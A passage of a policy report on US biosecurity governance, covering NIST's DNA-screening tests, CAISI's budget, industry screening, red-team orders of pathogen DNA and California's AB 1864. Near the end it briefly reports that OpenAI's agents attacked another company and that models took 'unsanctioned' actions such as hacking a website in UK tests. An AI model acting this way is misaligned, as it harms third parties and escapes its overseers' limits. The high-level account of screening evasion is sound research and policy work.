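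The pandemic office can't have done much for the research policy, because it was empty for most of the time OSTP was writing it and Brenner arrived only a few weeks before publication. The White House said it had brought her in to help with several outbreaks. She had been in place longer when the screening policy appeared, but there is no public evidence that she worked on it.

A former official blamed the delay on turnover at the NSC and OSTP, and told NOTUS that the government could not do long-term policy between agencies "when they don't have the people to coordinate that". The explanation is plausible, and the official knew the system but is an anonymous critic. The administration has given no detailed account of its own.

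### Would new offices help?

Supporters of new offices can point to the long delays to both 2026 policies, whereas Biden's screening framework came out almost on time and his administration had a working pandemic office. Another former official told NOTUS that agencies sometimes find it hard to coordinate on their own and that "somebody needs to break the tie".

The comparison is imperfect because the later job was harder. Replacing companies' own declarations with federal verification required more agencies to agree on more difficult questions. OSTP also had only 90 days under Trump's order, compared with 180 under Biden's. Better staffing would probably have helped, but it might not have prevented the whole delay.

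The case against new offices is that they add another layer. OSTP finished both policies without a new office. A biotechnology office would have joined OSTP, the NSC and the pandemic office in the White House, and its director would have had to work through a committee with three leaders. If nobody had final authority, adding an office could lead to more meetings and delay policy even further. Coyle's examples from the weapons office suggest that dispersing some work can also help.

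For writing policy, this record supports filling existing jobs more than creating new ones. The pandemic office already has a broad enough mandate and is close to the president. With a full staff, it could help OSTP settle disputes without waiting for Congress. A new White House office would need the same kind of people, and a president who didn't want it could leave it empty too.

The commission has a stronger case for a single agency when it comes to running a policy. Someone has to keep the list of dangerous sequences current, check suppliers and follow up on violations for years after the White House has moved on. The 2026 screening policy divides this work among NIST, the funding agencies and law enforcement. A single agency could be responsible for all of it, and Congress could more easily see whether it was failing. But creating one now would disrupt a policy that takes full effect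 in October 2027, so it would make more sense to begin with NIST and consolidate later if the divided system didn't work.

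## Have staff and budget cuts weakened the agencies responsible?

NIST has the most to do under the 2026 screening policy, which makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". There is no public evidence that cuts have damaged its work on DNA screening, which grew in 2025 and 2026. But its new duties go far beyond anything it has done. Staff losses elsewhere in the government are well documented, but their effect on biosecurity is mostly inferred.

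### Proposals, budgets and departures

In news reports, "cuts" can mean proposed budget reductions, enacted ones or staff losses. The president proposes a budget, but Congress decides how much money to provide. An agency can lose staff even if its budget stays the same, and a court, Congress or the agency itself may later reverse a dismissal.

The White House requested $46.8 billion for civilian research and development for fiscal year 2026, 36 percent less than the $73 billion enacted for 2025, according to Federal News Network's *Federal science agencies facing a ‘generational loss,’ nonprofit says* (2026). Because this was a request, it doesn't show what any agency lost.

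Science-related agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, leaving about 726,000, according to a study covered by Federal News Network. The study was by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes effective government. The drop was about 14 percent, compared with about 12 percent for the whole federal workforce. Because the study compared two dates, its losses exclude anyone an agency dismissed but took back by February 2026.

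But the "science-related" category includes the Forest Service and the National Park Service, so the total is a poor measure of cuts to biosecurity. The National Science Foundation, which lost about a third of its staff, is more relevant because it funds biologists and will have to enforce the screening rule on their grants. Certification should make enforcement easier, but staff will still have to deal with violations.

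A proposed cut can also lead to layoffs before Congress votes on it. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, an Energy Department laboratory in Colorado, let go 114 people in May 2025 and another 134 in February 2026. Its spokesman told Aguilar (*National Laboratory of the Rockies axes another 134 positions*) that the second round was meant to adjust to "existing and projected funding levels" and to the department's priorities. The laboratory works on energy, and there is no sign these cuts affected biosecurity.

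### What NIST already does

NIST's screening program is separate from CAISI and draws on the institute's specialists in biological measurement, engineering biology and cybersecurity. NIST has built a set of test sequences, each 200 base pairs long, to measure how well screening software distinguishes dangerous DNA from harmless DNA. Six developers of screening tools have tried the test set.

In August 2025, NIST began monthly tests of DNA providers. Three outside organizations hand out a set of 1,000 sequences, and each participating provider marks every sequence as "flag" or "no flag". Only 400 count toward the score, half of them dangerous and half harmless. To pass, a provider must catch more than 95 percent of the dangerous ones and be right more than 75 percent of the time overall. In the results to July 2026, the median provider caught 96.75 percent, so it would have missed six or seven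 of the 200 dangerous sequences. The median does not show how badly the weakest providers did, and NIST receives the results without the providers' names.

NIST has also placed test orders. In June 2025 it ordered DNA containing fragments of the smallpox virus for its work on tests that detect related viruses. The provider flagged the order and put NIST through a customer check. NIST then sent the same order to other companies. Of twelve orders in all, nine led to some follow-up. In the other three cases, the company didn't screen for dangerous sequences, judged the sequence safe, or recognized NIST as a legitimate customer. The last explanation shows a weakness in the method, because an attacker would not be a customer the company already trusts.

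Working with Microsoft and Twist, NIST used safe proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones and found that AI tools could produce versions with much the same predicted structure as the originals, but that these versions did not necessarily work. A later project with Profluent measured about 40,000 enzyme variants in just over two months. Results like these could help NIST decide which redesigned sequences belong on a list of concern.

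Most of this happened while the wider government was shrinking, which is evidence that cuts have not crippled the program. In August 2026, Hopkins described NIST's benchmarks as "maturing" and advised the government to build on them.

### What the 2026 policy adds

The duties in the table come from NTI's account of the policy. The middle column comes from NIST's description of its program on October 1, 2026, five weeks before the policy came out. The last column is an inference from comparing the two.

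| Duty under the policy | What NIST had in October 2026 | What it still seems to need |
|---|---|---|
| Write standards for screening and verification | A draft guide for providers, and contributions to international standards | Final standards that suppliers can be held to |
| Verify screening software | Monthly tests with 200-base sequences | A finished 50-base test, and results with names attached |
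| Maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm behind it | Experience of removing harmless sequences from its test sets | An official list, with staff to keep it current |
| Red-team screeners and suppliers | Twelve test orders | Regular tests, preferably under other names |
| Standardize the reporting of flagged orders | Plans to test secure transfer of screening data | Procedures and timelines agreed with law enforcement |
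| Verify conditions for offline use of benchtop synthesizers | Nothing specific to these machines | A way to test them |

NIST therefore has existing tests to build on, but they are voluntary, and providers face no consequences for doing poorly in a given month. Once providers need NIST's approval to sell to federally funded laboratories, those that fail will want explanations, retests and perhaps appeals. Handling these requests takes more people than sending out a test set each month, and NIST has until October 2027 to get everything running.

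The closest thing to a missed task is the 50-nucleotide version of NIST's test set, which the agency was still developing on October 1, 2026, twelve days before the 2024 framework's 50-nucleotide minimum took effect. The promised guidance on function-based screening was also late, and Ram did not say why.

A staff shortage caused by the cuts could explain both delays, but that is only a guess. The decision to replace the framework could also explain them, because NIST could not know until November what the new rules would require.

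### How much money would NIST need?

NIST's description of the screening program doesn't include a budget or staff count. The best available comparison is the $5 million a year in H.R. 3029, the House bill on voluntary standards. The 2026 policy adds verification and red-teaming to the kind of work that bill would pay for, so $5 million is more likely to be a minimum than a full budget.

Even that $5 million might not be extra money. According to congress.wiki, the bill as introduced would take it from the funds authorized for NIST's laboratory work, which could leave less for other research.

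The policy also came at a bad time for getting new money. Fiscal year 2027 began five weeks before the White House published it, and in early December Congress was working on a stopgap spending bill. Stopgaps usually hold agencies to roughly the previous year's spending and discourage them from starting anything new. NIST could move people from other projects or charge suppliers for verification, if it has the authority. Otherwise it might verify only a few screeners at first, which would favor companies that already use the best-known software.

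### CAISI's small, flat budget

Congress did not cut CAISI's budget, which was $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over that time, the number of companies with testing agreements rose from two to five and the models became much more capable, so the same budget pays for less testing of each model.

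Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernizing technology. It reports that the equivalent British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The two comparisons agree if the second excludes the loan, and both then imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

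The center also lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, the new director, after four days. It had realized that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed by MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, left about three months later. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, and the center still had no permanent leader in November. Raman is therefore running the office that tests AI models and is also responsible for getting DNA screening verified within a year.

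The center has also lost other staff, though the Associated Press does not say how many. OSTP director Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the government struggles to recruit people who can test models because they can easily earn more in the private sector.

The center's most visible failure is that it no longer publishes its assessments of AI models. Transformer reports that the administration stopped publication in June, which a larger budget would not have changed. It is harder to judge how the center's size affects its tests. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have had too few people to find weaknesses, or may have reported them privately.

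On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill that would make the center permanent and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, H.R. 9363, would allow $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources attributed the lower figure to a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million. Congress would still have to pass a spending bill to provide the money.

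### The health agencies

In a letter of June 9, 2026, a group that advocates for NIH employees described an "unstable research environment", low morale and a loss of expertise, according to Federal News Network. The letter is good evidence of how some employees see the agency, but weaker evidence that any particular safeguard has failed.

A few weeks later, the July 2026 policy on high-risk research gave the agency more work. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that institutions must assess all their life-science research, including work that nobody had thought dangerous. Universities will do the first round of checks, which shifts much of the burden to them. But they will send doubtful cases on for federal review, and cautious universities may send many. If NIH has too few specialists to handle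 these cases, the first effect scientists notice will probably be long waits for approval.

In September 2026, ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, still told readers on its web page to wait for a new screening framework. OSTP, the White House science office, was responsible for writing the framework, so the delay does not show that ASPR was weakened.

The CDC helps run the Federal Select Agent Program for dangerous pathogens and toxins. Losing inspectors there would matter more for biosecurity than much larger staff losses elsewhere in the CDC, so the agency's total headcount is a poor guide to how cuts affect it. There is no public sign that cuts have caused the program to miss inspections.

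### A documented case at the Energy Department

The clearest link between staff cuts and weaker security is in nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has its largest workload since the Cold War, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors. The auditors found that staff reductions had led the agency to cut back its oversight of how nuclear material is protected, according to *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026). The agency had also lost more people than it had recently hired.

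The auditors identified both the task that suffered and the reason, and that kind of evidence is missing for biosecurity. The same agency oversees Los Alamos, the laboratory that worked with OpenAI on AI and biology, but the finding concerns nuclear material and does not show that the biological work suffered. Congress could ask the auditors to examine NIST in the same way before October 2027, while there is still time to add staff.

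### The administration's case

The administration's argument is largely about priorities. In January 2026, Kratsios told Congress that NIST should "focus on what NIST is really good at", meaning developing standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. He supported making CAISI permanent, but wanted it, like NIST, to concentrate on standards because they would help industries adopt AI.

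That reasoning supports NIST's work on DNA screening, much of which is writing standards and measuring whether software meets them. It gives less support to deceiving suppliers to test their defenses or keeping a secret set of questions about weapons. By July, Kratsios was also saying that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" and calling its testing of models important. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had attacked another company, and Obernolte cited the attack at the hearing as proof that the center's work was urgent.

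New money is going mainly to research that uses AI. At the same hearing, Kratsios said that total federal funding for science would fall in 2027, while the government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If some of that money pays for new biological models, the offices that are supposed to test models and screen DNA will have more work but not necessarily bigger budgets.

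## How far have companies and nonprofits filled the gaps?

Private groups were doing some of this work long before the 2026 screening policy assigned it to NIST. DNA companies have shared a screening protocol since 2009, and nonprofits offer free screening software that small providers can use. Companies that follow the protocol make most of the world's made-to-order DNA, but they are probably a minority of sellers. AI developers have added safeguards against biological misuse to their most capable models, while makers of biological design tools have mostly made promises.

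### The industry protocol

In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London apartment, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. Five major DNA providers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members commit to a Harmonized Screening Protocol, under which they screen sequences and customers, keep records, refuse and report suspicious orders, and comply with relevant laws.

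The consortium had 23 members in 2022. By 2025 it had 40, from ten countries, according to the Twist Bioscience slide presentation *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (Diggans, 2025). Members meet monthly to compare worrying experiences, and share a pathogen database and a form for reporting suspicious orders. Hopkins notes that the Chinese companies BGI and Tsingke take part.

To join the consortium, a company had to show that it could screen, but as of 2022 the consortium did not retest members, so membership did not show that a company could still screen.

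Members are usually estimated to account for about 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis, and NTI has similarly said that about one in five orders probably goes unscreened. Coverage looks much lower when counted by company. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that can be identified from public information. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, but researchers in 15 African countries told IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, in interviews that the providers they used did little or no screening.

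Both figures can be right, because a few large companies make most of the DNA. For security, the number of companies probably matters more, since a dangerous customer needs only one seller.

### Free tools and shared standards

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva, offers a free, open-source screening program called the Common Mechanism. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the program flags matches of 50 base pairs or more, which is also the minimum length in the 2026 policy. NTI started the project with the World Economic Forum. Zakaria and colleagues, who include staff of IBBIS and SecureDNA, explain that IBBIS is based in Switzerland so that it won't appear to serve any one government.

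SecureDNA, a nonprofit in Basel, offers another free tool, which encrypts orders before checking them so that customers' designs stay private. It can screen sequences as short as 30 nucleotides with few false alarms, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay written for the Institute for Progress by staff of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity projects. The essay concludes that no provider can credibly claim in 2026 that screening sequences is too expensive.

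Checking customers is harder to automate. It can mean looking up someone's publications and employer and whether they appear on sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which this cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, at similar or better accuracy. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so a human check on a new customer who places one small order could equal a fifth of the price, though the cost matters much less for a customer who returns every month.

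Customer checks were also less developed than order checks from the start. Edward You, who represented the FBI when officials drafted the 2010 guidance, writes in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the group did much less work on customers' intentions than on their orders. Its members knew more about biology than about human behavior.

Providers also need to agree on what to look for. Wheeler, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, warned that companies were drawing up their own lists of dangerous sequences, so an order that one refused might be filled by another. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which brings together DNA companies, toolmakers, scientists and policymakers, has since categorized more than 1.1 million sequences by risk. NIST could save much time by using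 this work as the starting point for its official list. EBRC and IBBIS are working on a similar baseline for customer checks.

An international technical standard for screening, ISO 20688-2, has existed since 2024. Countries and companies can choose whether to adopt it.

### Can the software catch AI-designed proteins?

In October 2025, *Science* published a study of AI-redesigned proteins by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and his colleagues. CSIS had cited an earlier version. The team prompted developers to repair their screening software. Because the researchers redesigned the proteins on computers but did not make them, the study could not show how many would have been harmful. NIST's later laboratory work with safe stand-ins suggests that many might not have functioned.

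After the repair, it was still unclear how well the software would screen short pieces of DNA. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested this in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), using 5,505 sequences, most of them redesigned versions of harmful proteins. They divided the corresponding DNA into about 700,000 fragments, each 25 to 200 nucleotides long. They added about 170,000 fragments from 1,036 harmless proteins and had four screening tools label every fragment "flag" or "no flag".

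The researchers scored each tool with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN count the dangerous and harmless sequences that the tool labels correctly. FP counts false alarms and FN counts misses. A perfect tool scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a tool that is always wrong scores −1. The measure suits screening because a tool can't get a high score just by flagging everything.

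Two of the four tools did about as well on fragments as on whole proteins, down to roughly 50 nucleotides. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. Scores at 50 nucleotides still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a provider's choice of software matters. NIST will have to set a minimum score when it verifies screeners for the 2026 policy.

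These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than it may sound. The researchers used only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had already flagged when whole. The study therefore measures how well the tools still detect those proteins when the DNA is in pieces, and provides little evidence about designs that the tools miss altogether. The researchers also counted a protein as caught if the software flagged any of its fragments, which assumes that the provider sees them all. Several of the researchers work for companies that make the tools or sell DNA, though they reported the weaker results.

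Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the repaired software works against the design tools in wide use today, but they expect it to become less effective as those tools improve. Developers have begun building software that predicts what a sequence does or considers a customer's other orders, but none of it is ready for daily use. Wittmann and colleagues are not sure that anyone could recognize a short, heavily altered fragment as dangerous from its sequence alone. The provider would then have to rely on what it knows about the customer, and customer checks have been the weakest part of screening.

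The researchers also withheld the detailed data because it could help someone evade screening, but scientists who need it can apply through IBBIS. This is a small working example of the managed access that experts have proposed for hazardous biological data.

### Do providers screen as they promise?

Good screening software is of little use if a provider doesn't run it or ships a flagged order anyway. Zakaria and colleagues describe a red-team study in which an invented organization with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. Of the 38 providers tested, 36 shipped the fragments, including 12 of the 13 consortium members.

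IFP says that experts fiercely disputed the methods of what appears to be the same study. None of the providers could see what the others were sending, which explains why no one noticed that the whole genome was being ordered. It is a weaker defense for selling part of the genome to an organization that didn't exist.

Other tests have not been published. With support from Sentinel Bio, EBRC planned to test providers in 2024 and 2025, using customers with different characteristics and sequences of different risk, according to its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*. The IFP essay draws on one unpublished study that its writers worked on with EBRC, and on evidence they saw from two others, carried out in 2023 and 2024. It reports that these studies confirm that screening is inadequate across the industry. It also says that some companies that claimed to comply with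 the 2024 framework did not screen well enough.

Keeping the details private makes sense, since they would show which providers are easiest to fool. But the people summarizing the results also campaign for mandatory screening, and outsiders can't check their account. A summary without company names, perhaps from a government auditor, would help.

The typical provider missed few dangerous sequences in NIST's monthly tests, which give a better impression of screening than undercover orders do. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because providers know when NIST is testing them and only have to label sequences correctly. An undercover order also tests whether staff investigate the customer and are prepared to lose the sale. Nobody has published an audit that would let a laboratory compare providers by name.

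### AI developers' safeguards

Anthropic switched on stricter protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but said it could no longer rule this out. Separate programs called classifiers check users' requests and the model's answers, and block help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also tightened security around the model's weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers.

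OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can use websites and other software to carry out tasks. As a precaution, the company treated it as having "High" biological capability under its own safety framework. One program picks out conversations about biology, and a second checks them for dangerous content. OpenAI can also suspend users' accounts.

Safeguards of this kind were still in use in late 2026, and at least one developer was still adjusting them. The Anthropic model in SecureBio's tracking began answering more harmless biology prompts in November, but a biologist could still expect it not to answer many ordinary questions. Answering more harmless questions does not necessarily make a model less safe, since better classifiers should block fewer of them while also missing fewer dangerous ones. But a developer with strict filters may lose scientists to a competitor with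 looser ones, much as a careful DNA company may lose an order.

These protections work only while the developer controls the model, and a company can choose not to add them. The companies also decide what to block and when the protections are good enough.

### Promises from makers of design tools

In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins published voluntary commitments to buy DNA only from providers that follow industry screening standards, and to help identify and reduce the risks of their own tools. The first commitment is easy to keep. It resembles the funding condition that the White House announced the next month, but it also applies to scientists without federal grants.

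The second promise leaves more to each scientist's judgment. The commitments don't require a developer to keep a tool on its own servers or check who is using it. Epoch AI's later survey found very few design tools with documented safeguards, so the pledge plainly did not make safeguards normal. Because the survey didn't separate signatories from everyone else, it can't show whether signatories kept their word.

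The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 went further and left data on dangerous viruses out of training. But other researchers later trained Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had left out.

David Baker, the Nobel laureate who helped lead the 2024 effort, also signed the June 2026 open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. Mandatory screening would check customers who never signed a designers' pledge, which no such pledge can do.

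### Why DNA providers ask for binding rules

DNA providers are unusual in asking the government to regulate them. Screening delays some orders, as Gammack notes, so a provider that skips it can win business on speed as well as price. Zakaria and colleagues add that such a provider may attract customers whose orders other providers would question.

A company gains little from screening, because the public receives most of the benefit if it prevents an attack. IFP points out that there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and that without good records it would be hard to trace misused DNA to its maker. A manager could reasonably conclude that careless screening is unlikely to harm the company.

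Serious arguments support continuing with voluntary action. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that industry can write rules quickly, change them as technology changes, and draw on its own expertise. The consortium had a protocol a year before HHS published its first guidance. The same article cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funds. If so, the 2026 policy already reaches most of the US market, and voluntary screening has to cover only the rest.

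However, a buyer who wanted to avoid scrutiny would look in the remaining quarter. Some "voluntary" screening is also a response to government rules. IFP describes a German provider that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Most providers still show no public sign of screening, although the consortium and its allies have had almost two decades to persuade everyone else and free software has been available in recent years.

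*Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), a University of Virginia summary of a paper by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian, describes an industry-led plan for enforcing standards. Industry could produce better technical rules than Congress would, but a trade group can only expel a member, and the expelled company could go on selling DNA.

The larger providers stand to gain commercially from a mandate, which is a reason to design the rules carefully. Hopkins suggests public NIST standards and a wider choice of outside screening services, which would reduce the burden on small companies. But the voluntary system still has no way to deal with a company that declines to take part. Gammack also asks for audits and penalties, and the request is more credible because these would expose companies like his to some risk.

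### Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030

In June 2026, the IFP essay proposed four conditions that would count as success by 2030:

- More than 80 percent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers screen both orders and customers.
- A malicious buyer cannot easily tell which providers might let an order through.
- Genetic material stays cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers.
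- In realistic red-team tests, 90 percent of providers correctly identify sequences of concern.

The first target counts companies, so it can't be compared directly with the consortium's 80 percent share of production. IFP estimates that about 200 companies worldwide provide gene-length DNA. The consortium has 40 members, and not all of them sell genes, so by that estimate it includes less than a fifth of these providers. Some companies outside the consortium also screen, but nobody has published a reliable count.

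Sentinel Bio based the 80 percent figure partly on a model it built with Rocco Casagrande, a biotechnologist. In the model, an imaginary attacker goes through a series of steps, each with its own probability. The attacker may give up before ordering, find a provider that doesn't screen, or get past one that does. If a provider catches the order, it may report the attacker to the police. An attacker who fails but remains free can try again.

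In this model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent of providers achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50 to 60 percent. According to the essay, nothing special happens at exactly 80 percent, which was chosen as an ambitious but concrete goal. The result depends on how easily attackers give up and how often the police catch them, and there is little evidence on either.

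IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had it. The comparison illustrates how uncertainty can deter people, but it fits the model badly. In the model, screening by such a small share of DNA providers would be nearly useless. A likely reason for the difference is that a professional car thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, while someone planning a biological attack may need to succeed only once.

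The second target may also conflict with the 2026 policy. Federally funded laboratories need to know which suppliers are certified, but IFP warns that a public list of companies that screen would also reveal those that don't. A law covering every supplier would ease the conflict, because buyers would then have to assume that any company might be screening.

On November 6, the day after the White House released the policy, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, called it a big step toward Sentinel Bio's goals. They also wrote that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself because there are new ways to assemble genomes. Sentinel Bio now puts more emphasis on shorter sequences and benchtop synthesizers, although it knows of nobody who works full-time on securing the synthesizers. If screening became much less reliable, it would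 consider moving its money elsewhere.

### Who pays for the nonprofits' work

Donors pay for much of this. Sentinel Bio has helped fund EBRC's tests, Active Site's laboratory trial of language models, and Fourth Eon Bio, which is developing screening based on function. It is also supporting a credential system that would let researchers prove their legitimacy once for several DNA companies and AI platforms. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium started with philanthropic money and now gets part of its income from members' dues.

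The sums involved in this work can be small. *Continued development of Commec, IBBIS's open-source DNA screening tool*, on the charitable funding site Manifund, is a request for between $206,000 and $420,500 to develop the Common Mechanism for another year. Donors get their money back if pledges don't reach the minimum. Even the higher amount is less than a tenth of the $5 million a year that the House's voluntary standards bill would authorize for NIST.

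IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, and some of them have several roles. Alexanian spent years building the Common Mechanism at IBBIS, helped write both studies of screening software, and advised on policy before joining Sentinel Bio in November to run its DNA security program. Such a small field makes cooperation easy but leaves few independent experts to check the results.

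The 2026 policy could help keep the free tools going, because suppliers will need a screener that NIST has verified. If the Common Mechanism passes, a small supplier might prefer it to a commercial product. IBBIS would then have to keep the software up to NIST's standard every year, and it is still asking donors to pay for the next year.

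## Have US states and other governments gone further?

Unlike Congress, California has passed a law requiring companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the state to screen orders from private customers as well as federally funded ones. The requirement starts in January 2027. The European Union has proposed a similar requirement with much larger penalties, but it is not yet law. Britain still relies on voluntary guidance.

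### California's DNA screening law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1864 on September 30, 2026, and CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) lists it as chapter 852 of that year's statutes. The Assembly approved the final version 77 to 0. *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), a June analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, names two AI policy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, as the bill's sponsors. It lists Anthropic among the supporters and reports no timely opposition.

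Under California's AB 1864, a company may not make synthetic DNA or RNA in the state, or sell or deliver it to a customer there, unless it follows the 2024 federal screening framework and posts a public declaration that it does (full text in GovBuddy, *AB 1864*, 2026). Makers of benchtop synthesizers have the same duty. Because the law covers production as well as sales, a California company that ships everything abroad must also screen, which S. 3741 apparently would not require. The law requires everything the framework says suppliers "should" do, but leaves anything "encouraged" optional.

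The law uses the September 2024 version of the framework, and no federal successor will apply unless the legislature amends the law. The White House replaced the framework five weeks after Newsom signed the law, so California will enforce rules that the federal government has dropped. Supporters quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee described an arrangement that would have let the state's public health department adopt newer federal guidelines, but the final text omits it. A company that supplies both a federally funded university and a private firm in California will have to follow two sets of rules, which overlap considerably.

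The framework's stricter second stage, with its 50-nucleotide minimum and function-based screening, will apply in California from October 13, 2027, a year after the date set in the framework. Suppliers will also have to look for short pieces that the same customer could assemble into something dangerous. They will have to check even a private California firm's order for a harmless 60-nucleotide piece, which no federal rule requires.

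Suppliers were still waiting for federal guidance on function-based screening in October 2026, and the California law doesn't require any state agency to write its own. Suppliers may end up using whatever guidance NIST produces for the new federal policy.

A violation can cost up to $5,000 for each day it continues, compared with $1,000 in the May version of the bill. The maximum for a full year is about $1.8 million. S. 3741 would cap damages against a company at $750,000, possibly for the whole case. The penalty for failing to check a single order is less clear, since a court might decide that the violation lasted only a day.

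Detecting violations is the bigger problem. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the law doesn't provide for inspections or tests of screening software, so the attorney general would probably have to rely on a complaint, a news story or someone else's red-team test. The federal policy covers fewer buyers than California's law, but it has a much better way of finding out whether suppliers screen properly.

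California's earlier attempts help explain why AB 1864 requires so little. In 2021 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required suppliers either to join the International Gene Synthesis Consortium or to have the state health department verify their screening. He objected that the department would have to charge companies fees before the program existed. In 2022 the state passed a narrower law that requires California State University, and asks the University of California, to write guidance on buying from responsible suppliers. AB 1864 creates no program that needs funding, so it avoids Newsom's 2021 objection.

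Newsom also asked in 2021 whether "a patchwork of state and federal regulations" was the best way to handle an international problem. Gammack credits California for acting but thinks state rules are "easy to route around". The California law would not apply if a buyer had DNA made in another state and delivered there. A national supplier might find it simpler to treat all its customers alike, though it doesn't have to.

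A state law that affects companies elsewhere can also conflict with the US Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. The Senate Judiciary Committee expected AB 1864 to survive a challenge. Courts generally accept a law that treats companies inside and outside the state equally, unless its burden on trade is clearly excessive compared with the local benefit.

The law matters most for research that federal funding rules don't cover. An estimated 25 percent of US research on human pathogens receives no federal money, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A New York bill would extend screening there too. The state Assembly passed it on March 23, 2026, and it then went to the Senate health committee, according to PRIA's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers and manufacturers* (2026). Unlike California's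 bill, it had not become law at that point.

### State rules for AI models

California also regulates companies that build frontier models. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report specified critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The catastrophic risks the law covers include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

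The law goes further than the federal government's voluntary agreements because covered developers can't opt out. But each developer writes its own framework, so the law doesn't specify which biological tests to run or what result should stop a release. Two later laws could make the companies' claims easier to check. SB 813 sets up a system for independently auditing whether AI models comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither is specifically about biology, and their value for biosecurity will depend largely on whether the auditors know enough about it.

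### The United Kingdom

Britain published screening guidance for DNA suppliers and their customers on October 8, 2024. Like the 2023 guidance from HHS, it covers sequences, customers and benchtop synthesizers, and explains what to do with a suspicious order. It is voluntary, and Hopkins notes that Britain has nothing comparable to the American funding condition to back it up.

That may change. In August 2026, The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report that ministers were considering new legislation on biological weapons. One option was to amend existing laws to make companies verify that their customers were legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities. The report cited unnamed people familiar with the discussions, and the government publicly promised only to "take whatever action is necessary".

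Ministers were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions that hold large collections of genome data. Depending on the details, an intervention could control the use of training data, which US agencies have not attempted. It could equally govern who profits from British data or who is allowed to see it.

Britain's strongest contribution so far is probably its AI Security Institute, which it set up in 2023 to test advanced models. The institute took part in the joint biological tests of late 2024 and, unlike its American counterpart, still publishes results. In the summer of 2026 it published findings about computer security rather than biology, reporting that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken "unsanctioned" actions during tests, including hacking a website.

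### The European Union

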